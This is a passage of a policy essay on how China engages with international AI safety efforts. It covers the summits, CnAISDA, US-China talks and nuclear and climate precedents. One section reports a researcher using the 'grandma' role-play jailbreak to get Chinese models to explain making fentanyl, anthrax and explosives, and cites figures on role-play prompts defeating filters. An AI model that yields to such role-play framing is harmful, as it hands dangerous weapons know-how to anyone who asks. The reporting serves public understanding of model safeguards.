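On the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, a small group of leaders, almost all from rich democracies, met by video and issued a declaration without China. Chinese officials attended the ministers' session the next day, but China did not join the 27 countries and the European Union that signed the ministers' statement. That statement went further than Bletchley because the signatories agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Beijing does not seem to have explained its decision. It may have disliked the thresholds, resented its absence from the leaders' session, or not wanted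 to endorse cooperation among safety institutes when it had no such institute.

Chinese companies were less reluctant. In Seoul, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks stating how much risk they would tolerate and what they would do if a model exceeded it. The Beijing company Zhipu signed, and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed during the Paris summit the following February. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 as a domestic version of these commitments. Its seventeen signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and the alliance that organised it takes guidance from the industry ministry. Officials were apparently willing to have companies adopt an idea from a Western-backed summit, provided that a domestic organisation sponsored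 the Chinese version.

China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit and signed its main statement. The United States and Britain, which had founded the first two AI safety institutes, refused to sign. Britain objected that the text did too little to address national security and the practical side of global governance. China's signature suggests that its leaders will endorse a text negotiated at a Western summit when they like its contents. It is only weak evidence that they fear losing control of AI, because the statement was mostly about open, inclusive and sustainable AI.

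The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a voluntary declaration, mainly about spreading access to AI and its benefits. China endorsed it along with more than eighty other governments, this time including the American and British ones. The summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, so the size of the Chinese delegation would be weak evidence of China's policy.

China took part in all four AI summits. The only text it did not sign asked governments to define a dangerous level of risk. One refusal is not enough to show whether China objected to the risk thresholds or to the other signatories.

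### An institute for meeting foreigners

Singer and his colleagues based their study of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents and media reports. They describe a small group of well-connected experts who wanted a Chinese institute after seeing Britain and the United States establish theirs at Bletchley. In June 2024, the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference, and several Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically. A month later, the Third Plenum called for an AI safety system. Websites purporting to represent a Chinese institute then appeared. In September, Zeng Yi showed the United Nations a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". No official announcement followed for months.

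CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose among them. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, and its website existed only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

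Several members of CnAISDA test models, but the association itself does not. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government at home. The researchers conclude that official support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation", although they think the experts who built the association are sincerely worried about catastrophe. They could not establish which ministry had approved it, so their conclusion about motive is an inference, but the association's English-only website and lack of other domestic duties support it well.

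The study also notes that France and India announced their own institutes a month before CnAISDA's launch, and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. By contrast, CnAISDA presented a paper in Paris that called for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". If Beijing had wanted only a seat, it could have had one with a blander agenda. The experts evidently used Beijing's wish to participate to get their own concerns into a document presented in China's name.

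The paper also proposed making the United Nations the central forum for consultation, with the safety institutes working alongside it. China usually prefers the UN, so accepting a role for the institutes was a concession. A government convinced that the institutes were tools of containment would have little reason to accept this, unless it hoped to change them from inside.

Whether CnAISDA found partners also depended on foreigners. When it appeared, the American institute was in turmoil and members of Congress had proposed limits on AI research with China. The next month, the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List. Singer and his colleagues thought Britain and Singapore were more likely partners. Singapore had already worked with the Beijing Academy on attacking models to find their weaknesses.

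### Geneva and the two-year gap

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who co-led the American side, had also worked on technology restrictions. Chinese officials therefore had a factual reason to connect the safety talks with American export policy.

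Each government published its own account. The White House said that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry agreed that AI brought opportunities and risks, and endorsed the UN as the main channel for governing it. It added that the Chinese delegation had taken a stern position against American restrictions and "suppression" (打压) in AI. American officials had told reporters beforehand that such restrictions were not negotiable. Neither government reported a joint decision.

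So suspicion, or at least resentment, affected what the delegations discussed in Geneva. There is no transcript to show how much time the complaint took up, or whether the two sides would have agreed on more without it.

No second round followed for more than two years, but the dates suggest causes other than Chinese distrust. The American election came six months after Geneva, and the new administration had little interest in safety talks with anyone. In July 2024 Beijing publicly suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, but it made no such announcement about the AI talks. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

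Xi and President Trump agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that they signed nothing on AI guardrails, and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not moving four months later. In July, the foreign ministry's Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to the Beijing News report *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). In August, the social media account linked to CCTV set its conditions for "substantive" talks.

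### The talks of September 2026

State media attacked Amodei's proposal for a slowdown in the same month as Chinese officials sat down to discuss AI risk with Americans. The sequence matters:

- On 7 September Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. Asked to confirm the talks, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning would say only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026).
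- On 8 September the American security agencies issued their advisory on distillation.
- On 12 September Amodei published his essay, and Global Times replied the next day.
- On 20 September Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led economic talks in New York, where officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).
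- On 24 September Xi and Trump met at the White House.
- On 26 September the two governments announced a continuing AI dialogue, with another round in November, and a channel for AI incidents.

Both governments had planned the talks before Amodei published his essay, so the talks were not a response to it. Neither the advisory nor the essay made Beijing cancel them. There is also no sign that Washington had met the conditions from August. Either those conditions were an opening negotiating position, or Beijing did not regard the September talks as "substantive".

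The setting had changed since Geneva. China's commerce ministry called the September meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). A vice premier and a treasury secretary are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva and can commit their governments to more. But a trade negotiation is a natural place to bring up chips. The Americans accepted this arrangement, which suits Chinese officials if they see safety and export controls as one subject.

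At the White House, Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths "rather than guard against each other" (而不是相互设防). According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he followed this mild complaint with an offer to continue the dialogue and work together against the misuse of AI. He also wanted humans to keep control of the technology. Trump was the one who resisted curbs on AI at that meeting, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

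CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups the summit produced. The incident channel is the most practical result, and it is close to what Xiao Qian asked for in May.

In November Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious AI incidents and so avoid misunderstandings, according to the Russian agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. A channel also works only if the other side responds. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between defence ministers.

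### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been technical-level conversations, but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). At about the same time, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the administration had begun work on a new round. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate round or published any result from one.

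Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the American account is more ambitious than the Chinese one. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety guardrails, without details. Neither agreement appears in Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). In that account, Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump proposes cooperation on "superintelligence", his administration's name for AI. The pledge on military AI is weak because only one government has described it, though it would extend the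 nuclear understanding that Xi reached with Biden.

The timing of the Shenzhen meeting also makes it a good test of whether suspicion shaped China's participation. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On the same day, Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, as China News Service reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). If suspicion governed participation, Xi had fresh reasons to refuse to discuss AI or to make the restrictions his main point. In the official Chinese account, he asked in general terms for better communication on trade, and his remarks on AI concerned only safety. That account may leave out sharper words, but it shows what Beijing wanted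 the public to read.

### The venues China prefers

China's diplomats have put their greatest effort into the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It encourages richer countries to share knowledge, training and technology, and calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which diplomats could read as an indirect objection to export controls. The resolution covers only civilian AI and is not binding. Four months earlier China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, so the two governments could support each other's resolutions when the wording was general enough.

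In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. China supported this work. Washington had previously been accused of using global safety rules to hold others back, but it now opposed them altogether. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members, and in Shenzhen Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

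China created its own venue, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Singer and his colleagues had picked as an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence. WAICO's declared purposes are to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. These purposes do not oblige members to let outsiders test their models.

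All these venues give developing countries a larger voice than Bletchley or the institutes' network did, and China can expect more support from those countries than from the G7. But China favoured the UN for governing technology long before anyone founded an AI safety institute, so suspicion of safety discourse cannot have created that preference, though it may have strengthened it.

### Four explanations

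Suspicion is one of four plausible reasons for this record. The others are exclusion by Western governments, the pursuit of status, and a policy of putting economic growth first.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Events that fit | Events that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of Western motives | China avoids Western-led meetings, or pulls out after new restrictions | Complaint about restrictions in Geneva; weak demand for licensed American chips | Attendance at Bletchley, New York and Shenzhen soon after new American measures |
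| Exclusion by others | China joins whatever it can and builds its own bodies where it cannot | Absence from the institutes' network; the founding of WAICO | Refusal to sign at the Seoul session it attended |
| Pursuit of status | China wants prominent seats, bodies to lead and texts that carry its name | CnAISDA's outward-facing design; a vice premier in Paris; WAICO's base in Shanghai | Unpublicised attendance at the leaders' meetings at Bletchley; no signature in Seoul |
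| Priority of economic growth | China accepts talks and voluntary texts but nothing that would slow its companies | The capacity-building resolution; CnAISDA's lack of testing powers; coolness towards a slowdown | Weak demand for licensed American chips; strict rules on political content |

Suspicion explains little about whether China attends talks that cover AI. China went to Bletchley two weeks after one set of chip controls, to New York twelve days after the distillation advisory, and to the Shenzhen meeting three days after another set of controls. The New York and Shenzhen meetings are imperfect tests, since the leaders and their trade officials also had tariffs and Taiwan to discuss and would probably have met anyway. Bletchley is a better test because it was about AI alone and China could have skipped it with little consequence.

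Exclusion explains the most obvious gap in China's record, its absence from the network of institutes. It doesn't explain why Chinese officials who attended in Seoul did not sign. Exclusion also overlaps with suspicion, because a government left out of one meeting has more reason to distrust the next. WAICO could be a response to exclusion, but China might have wanted to host its own organisation even if it had received every invitation.

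The pursuit of status is the best explanation for CnAISDA, which has an English website and no power to test models, and so is useful mainly for meeting foreigners. Status also explains why Beijing raised AI talks to the level of a vice premier but left their content vague. The weakness of this explanation is that almost any participation, or a refusal to participate, can count as a search for prestige.

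China's interest in economic growth is the best guide to which texts it will sign. It has endorsed texts about access, development and general principles, but did not join the one that was a step towards thresholds. Singer and his colleagues also judge that the leadership's immediate priority is promoting innovation for the sake of growth. But the government burdens AI companies when it cares enough about an issue, as its rules on political content show. Growth therefore seems to take priority over frontier safety, but not over everything.

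Chip purchases complicate the comparison between growth and suspicion as motives. A government that wanted fast growth above all would probably buy the best chips on offer. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because China was building its own supply. He has an interest in that account, and the licence terms may also have put buyers off. If he is right, Beijing is giving up some progress now so that Washington cannot cut off its supply later. That sacrifice would be better evidence of distrust than commentaries are, but the distrust concerns American control of chips, not warnings about runaway AI.

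The events of September fit easily with explanations based on growth and status. A slowdown would have held back China's progress, while a dialogue required no sacrifice and put Xi beside Trump as joint guardian of a dangerous technology. Suspicion can explain the hostility to Amodei but cannot by itself explain the talks. Bessent says openly that America must keep its lead, and he defended the chip restrictions in the same interview in which he announced the agreement on military AI, so it is hard to explain the talks by saying that Beijing distrusts Amodei but not Bessent. Exclusion explains little about September, since nobody excluded China from anything that month.

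China would often refuse the same proposals whether its motive was growth or suspicion, so telling the two apart would take a different kind of offer. One possibility is a slowdown without a built-in American advantage, for instance one paired with relaxed chip controls. If Beijing refused that too, growth would be the more likely reason. Another is a measure that wouldn't slow growth but would reveal a lot, such as promptly telling Washington that a Chinese model had escaped from a test. Reluctance to do that would suggest suspicion, or at least the secrecy that goes with it. The incident channel could provide this evidence once it has staff and rules, although outsiders may never learn what passes through it.

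### What changes when China attends

Suspicion has most plainly affected which subjects Chinese officials raise. In Geneva they spent part of a meeting about AI risk objecting to American restrictions. At Bletchley their vice-minister said every country has the right to develop AI. The complaint was softer at the White House and missing from the published account of Shenzhen, so it does not simply grow with each new restriction. It may depend more on how well the two leaders are getting on.

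Unofficial dialogues are a useful comparison because many of the Chinese participants share their government's grievances. Yet Fu Ying signed the Beijing statement on red lines and trade penalties, which goes far beyond anything her government has accepted. The unofficial talks that Xiao Qian described also covered loss of control. In October, weeks after the Washington summit, experts met at the Brookings Institution to work on how to run the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

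The two sides can evidently discuss frontier risk in detail despite Chinese suspicion of American motives. But these participants cannot commit China to anything, which makes it easier for them to be candid. They are also the people most interested in cooperation, so their meetings are weak evidence of how a sceptical official from a security ministry would behave.

Suspicion has had some influence on China's choice of venue, along with older habits. Mao Ning's objection to small circles in November 2026 repeats the language of the 2023 Initiative almost word for word, and WAICO gives that objection an institutional form. But Beijing has not insisted on its preferred venues. It launched CnAISDA at a summit in France, endorsed a declaration in India, and discussed AI with Americans in New York when WAICO was two months old.

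The effect of suspicion on China's commitments is the hardest to judge, because the United States has rarely asked for any. Amodei is a private citizen, and the US president opposed the slowdown he proposed. Beijing has therefore never had to respond to a US government offer to slow down if China did too. The commitments China has accepted are weak, but those on offer in 2026 were about as weak.

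## How China came to join nuclear and climate agreements it once distrusted

China's response to burdensome limits in other fields is the best guide to how it might respond to one on AI. Chinese leaders once described the main nuclear treaties as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and Chinese scientists later said something similar about proposed limits on greenhouse gases. China eventually joined agreements in both fields.

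### Zhou Enlai's objection to the test ban

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China was about a year away from its first test. That September Premier Zhou Enlai told a Kenyan delegation that the treaty was "a huge swindle" (translated in Wilson Center, *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)*, 1963). He said the three powers could give up testing in the atmosphere because they already had the data they needed. They could still test underground, build more weapons and help their allies get them, he argued, while peaceful countries that signed would have their hands and feet bound.

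This closely resembles the argument against Amodei's slowdown, that a leader proposes a halt when it has the least to lose by halting. Zhou was right about what the treaty allowed, but he left out that less radioactive fallout would benefit everyone. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, his government also made a counterproposal, that all countries destroy all their nuclear weapons and that a world summit discuss how. The nuclear powers were never likely to agree, so the offer carried little risk for China, but it became awkward later.

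The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked all others to forgo them. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) records that People's Daily called it "a big nuclear collusion" between the superpowers. China argued that the superpowers had to disarm first because their arsenals made other countries want the bomb. Chinese leaders were still calling the treaty a conspiracy in 1978.

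China's conduct did not closely match its public statements. In 1965, soon after China's first nuclear test, Foreign Minister Chen Yi said it was unrealistic to expect China to help others make atomic bombs, and China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya. Yet American intelligence indicated that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s, just as its public position was becoming more cooperative.

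### Reactors, isolation and the end of testing

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in January 1984. Medeiros attributes this largely to a bargain with Washington. China was short of electricity, and Deng Xiaoping's government wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000. It also had a nuclear industry of at least 100,000 people, most of whom did military work, and hoped foreign technology would help convert it to civilian use. American law required a cooperation agreement before US companies could sell reactors, and American negotiators would not conclude one until China accepted basic rules against spreading nuclear weapons. In 1982 China refused to put its nuclear exports under international inspection, but by the time it joined the agency it had promised to do so.

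China's reward was a cooperation agreement that went unused for more than a decade. Congress approved it in 1985 but attached conditions, partly because of Pakistan.

China did not join the NPT until March 1992. By then the treaty's terms suited it fairly well, because they recognise as nuclear powers only countries that tested a weapon before 1967, and China had done so in 1964. The treaty fixed a ranking of states, but it put China in the top group. China also had diplomatic reasons to join, since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 had left it isolated. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) adds that arms control became an important platform for dealing with other major powers after the Cold War.

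China decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, although suspicion of American motives persisted. That year US officials discovered a reactor that China was building in Algeria and accused China of making a secret deal. Chinese officials had given an American envoy the contract in 1988, but his office had not told the rest of the government. According to Medeiros, people in the Chinese nuclear industry began to suspect that Washington was using non-proliferation to keep competitors out of the market. Chinese commentators now make much the same charge against Anthropic.

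The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which also covers underground tests, required China to give up more. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe an argument between the foreign ministry and the weapons scientists. The scientists said China was not technically ready to stop testing, since the United States had tested far more and might build missile defences. The foreign ministry replied that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake. Japan had frozen its grant aid in protest at Chinese tests, and Kazakhstan and other neighbours had complained about fallout. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

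The leadership sided with the foreign ministry, but first it gave the scientists time for more tests. China carried out six in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

### Learning or adaptation

Political scientists disagree about why China joined these agreements. They say a government has learned if it changes its beliefs about what makes it secure, and has adapted if it keeps its old aims but adjusts its tactics to new circumstances. In a 1996 article on Chinese arms control, Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found more evidence of adaptation than of learning.

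Later, Johnston's *Social States* gave more weight to how taking part in international institutions affects officials. They may copy how others do things, respond to praise and shame, or be persuaded. Only persuasion is learning in the full sense, because a government that signs a treaty to avoid embarrassment may still think the treaty is bad for it.

*Coercive Engagement* gives a less friendly account of the test ban, which it describes as "rhetorical entrapment". China had demanded nuclear disarmament for decades, so other governments could quote its own words when it hesitated. The chapter says the United States succeeded without material threats or side payments. That may be true, but Japan's aid freeze was a material penalty.

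Gill and Medeiros also found that the foreign ministry won by appealing to China's national interests, and they saw little sign that the leaders had become more internationalist, which favours adaptation as the explanation. But Medeiros found that Chinese officials' acceptance of the rule against spreading nuclear weapons was weak in the early 1980s and widespread by the late 1990s. The foreign ministry had no disarmament division until 1982, but by 1997 it had a disarmament department. Perhaps China first joined for its own benefit, and the specialists it then needed came to believe in the rules.

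One way to distinguish learning from adaptation is to see which commitments survive a dispute. China stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own sales to Taiwan. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing cut off simple military exchanges but did not leave the NPT or resume nuclear testing. The new channel for AI incidents resembles those exchanges more than a treaty, so it could be among the first commitments Beijing suspends in the next crisis.

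### Copenhagen and the arithmetic of emissions

The climate dispute peaked at the Copenhagen summit in December 2009. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had set binding limits only for rich countries. In July 2009, leaders of the Group of Eight, which included no developing country, backed halving the world's emissions by 2050, with rich countries cutting theirs by 80 percent.

A target of halving global emissions would limit developing countries without mentioning them, even with the rich countries' seemingly generous 80 percent cut. Suppose that rich and developing countries each emit 50 units at the start. Halving the total leaves 50, and the rich countries' cut leaves them with 10. Developing countries then have 40 units, a fifth less than before, although they have most of the world's people and still need to build much of their housing, transport and industry. The Copenhagen Accord included neither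 the global target nor the 80 percent cut.

Ding Zhongli, a geologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had prepared figures for these negotiations. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2009) complained in *2050 年大气 CO2浓度控制*, a paper on controlling carbon dioxide by 2050, that a few countries dominated the discourse on cutting emissions. They wanted national quotas instead. In a second paper that year, Ding and colleagues examined seven plans from bodies such as the UN's climate panel and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They calculated that rich countries had emitted 7.54 times as much per person as developing countries between 1900 and 2005. The plans did not account for this and would also have allowed rich countries to emit 2.3 to 6.7 times as much per person from 2006 to 2050.

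The two inequalities can be combined. Let p be what developing countries emitted per person up to 2005, f what a plan allows them per person afterwards, and r the ratio of the rich countries' future allowance to theirs. Over the whole period, rich countries would emit

(7.54p + rf) / (p + f)

times as much per person. If f equals p, the result is about 4.9 under the most equal of the seven plans and 7.1 under the least equal. Even identical future allowances (r = 1) would leave a ratio of about 4.3. To equalise the totals, r would have to be negative, which means that rich countries would have to buy allowances from others or take carbon dioxide out of the air.

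A related proposal in Dialogue Earth gave each person an emissions budget of 2.33 tonnes a year from 1900 to 2050, or about 350 tonnes in total. A country that had averaged five tonnes per person a year until 2005 would already have used 530 tonnes per person. China's presentation to the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, similarly argued that if countries only converge on equal yearly emissions, those that develop later get less "emission space".

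Ding's arithmetic is a strong argument that equal percentage cuts are unfair, but a weaker defence of China in particular, because it averages China with much poorer countries. Oberheitmann (2009), who ran an environmental policy centre at Tsinghua University, noted that China accounted for about half of the growth in world emissions over the previous ten years, but he still favoured emission rights based on cumulative emissions per person. Counting from 1900 also holds people responsible for emissions made before anyone understood the harm.

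### What changed before Paris

In November 2014 Xi and President Obama announced their climate targets together. China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, and the United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. The Paris Agreement followed in December 2015.

By then the Chinese government had its own reasons to burn less coal. Thick smog covered Beijing in January 2013, and the public anger was hard to ignore. The government issued a national plan for cleaner air that September, and in March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution. Pollution made coal less attractive even to officials who cared little about the climate. It did not by itself require a climate pledge, because power stations can filter out much of what causes smog without reducing carbon dioxide.

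Chinese companies made most of the world's solar panels and were investing heavily in wind power and batteries, so an agreement that pushed other countries to buy these products would help them. Ten years earlier, emissions limits had looked mainly like a restriction on Chinese factories.

The terms had changed as well. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, rich countries are supposed to lead, and the text refers to countries' different responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances. The agreement sets no national quotas, so it neither adopted Ding's scheme nor imposed the ceiling he feared on China. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2017 and again in 2025, and China stayed both times, so American pressure cannot have been the only thing keeping it in.

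### The same conditions applied to AI

The AI column in this table refers to a slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed, since milder agreements raise few of these difficulties.

| | Nuclear agreements | Paris Agreement | AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it freeze a ranking? | Yes, but the NPT put China in the top group | No | Yes, with China second |
| Can others check compliance? | Largely, through inspections and earthquake sensors | Roughly, from fuel use and atmospheric measurements | Only in part: large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
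| Does China gain commercially? | Access to technology, though arms exporters lost sales | Yes, through clean energy exports | Very little, unless chips are part of the deal |
| Does the proposer also restrict China? | Yes, but it eased some restrictions in return for pledges | Mainly tariffs on solar panels | Yes, and with no offer to relax chip controls |

On all four counts, an AI slowdown looks harder for China to accept than the agreements it joined. The test ban is the closest precedent because it also locked in a technical gap. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand. But a country that wants only to deter attack needs enough weapons to retaliate, and improvements beyond that matter less. It is much less clear how much AI capability would be enough, since a company with the second-best model may lose its customers and an army in the same position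 may fear losing a war.

However, Gill and Medeiros point out that China refused to join talks on reducing nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining once the superpowers had cut their arsenals by half, but by 1988 it was asking for "drastic" cuts. Looking only at agreements that China joined would therefore exaggerate how easily it overcomes its suspicion.

It also matters which countries apply the pressure. By 1996 nearly all developing countries, which China claimed to represent, supported the test ban. Most of them now want more access to AI, so Beijing can reject a slowdown without losing their support. Beijing would find it harder to reject calls for testing and human control, because its own 2023 Initiative endorses both. If African and Asian governments asked China to let outsiders test its most capable models, they could quote that document, much as others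 once quoted China's calls for disarmament.

China's weapons scientists opposed the test ban, but Yao, Zeng and other leading Chinese computer scientists want limits on AI. Their support should make China more likely to join an AI agreement, although AI companies and the ministries that promote growth could oppose one, as the weapons scientists opposed the test ban.

Another difference is that few people who worry about frontier AI think they have decades to wait. China joined the NPT 24 years after it opened for signature, and signed a nuclear test ban 33 years after denouncing an earlier one.

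The comparison fails most seriously on export controls. In 1963, when Zhou called the test ban a swindle, the United States had an almost total trade embargo on China. By the 1980s, when China began to join nuclear agreements, Washington had ended the embargo and was opening up trade in technology. It still restricted particular goods and imposed sanctions several times, but used them as bargaining tools. In 1988 it lifted a freeze on liberalising high-technology sales after China promised to stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. In the early 1990s it lifted other sanctions in return for pledges on missile exports.

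US controls on AI chips are broader than any that came with the nuclear or climate agreements, and they affect a technology that China wants for its whole economy. Washington has not used the chip controls to obtain safety commitments, and Trump asked for money in return for letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

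## Whether Beijing uses safety language in the same way

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on its own AI technology, citing the danger of misuse as one reason. Western critics already suspected that Beijing's talk of AI safety served the Communist Party. The questions Chinese commentators ask about Washington therefore apply to Beijing too.

### Political content and chatbot tests

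The China Media Project, a research group, has made the most detailed case against Beijing. In 2025 its researcher Alex Colville examined the standards a model must meet before a company can file it with the internet regulator. Some sample test questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". Others treat negative foreign opinion of China as a national security risk.

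Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some and also praised official efforts. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such thing.

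A few questions can't show how often this happens, but they do show that the political rules affect answers to foreigners' harmless questions. A question about Uyghur culture is hardly a safety risk, even if, as Chinese officials could reply, every government forbids some speech. The standards also have ordinary aims. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of what appears to be one of them, tells developers to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have permission.

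In a later China Media Project article, Colville got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives, dangers that Western safety researchers would recognise. He used the "grandma" trick, in which the user asks for the recipe as a grandmother's bedtime story. OpenAI had closed that loophole long before, and it terminated the project's accounts after one attempt. Colville asks why a country with so many AI rules does worse at preventing this than one with hardly any.

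He answers that political control comes first. Huawei's figures suggest that technical weakness is also part of the explanation. The company retrained DeepSeek-R1 to be safer and, according to Business Today (2025), reported that the new version blocked politically sensitive content almost every time in normal use, but only about 40 percent of the time when users tried role-play or coded prompts. Since role-play can defeat even a Chinese developer's political filters, a similar failure on anthrax doesn't prove that the developer was indifferent to that risk.

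Colville also argues that China's leaders value AI governance mainly as a way to raise the country's standing. The government's 2017 AI plan put international status ahead of security and economic growth among AI's benefits. An official commentary described the regulator's 2025 safety framework as a way to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI could expand abroad.

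That is good evidence of a motive, but Chinese critics can cite similar evidence, since CSIS hoped the safety institutes would extend American leadership. Anyone who thinks this hope proves little about whether the institutes do useful work should treat the Chinese commentary the same way.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine.

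The draft would ban exports of AI technology for writing and mutating malicious code. It would also ban exports of models trained on what the state classes as "core data", and of powerful agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Exporters would need a licence for technology that uses AI to find software flaws, for some chip designs, and for the fast connections used in large computing clusters.

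Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, lists the thresholds for large models. The core technology of a model would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

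There are thresholds for agents too. One covers systems in which at least 60 agents can work together at once.

The draft has wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Companies could get nearly automatic licences for new open-source releases and for running their own data centres abroad. According to Rong, the draft would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters, but not the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

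The commerce ministry's spokesperson (2026) gave safety as the first reason for the AI controls. The spokesperson said that non-state groups or "malicious entities" could use AI that writes malware to attack critical infrastructure, and that the government wanted to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson also said that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, and that other major economies had similar controls.

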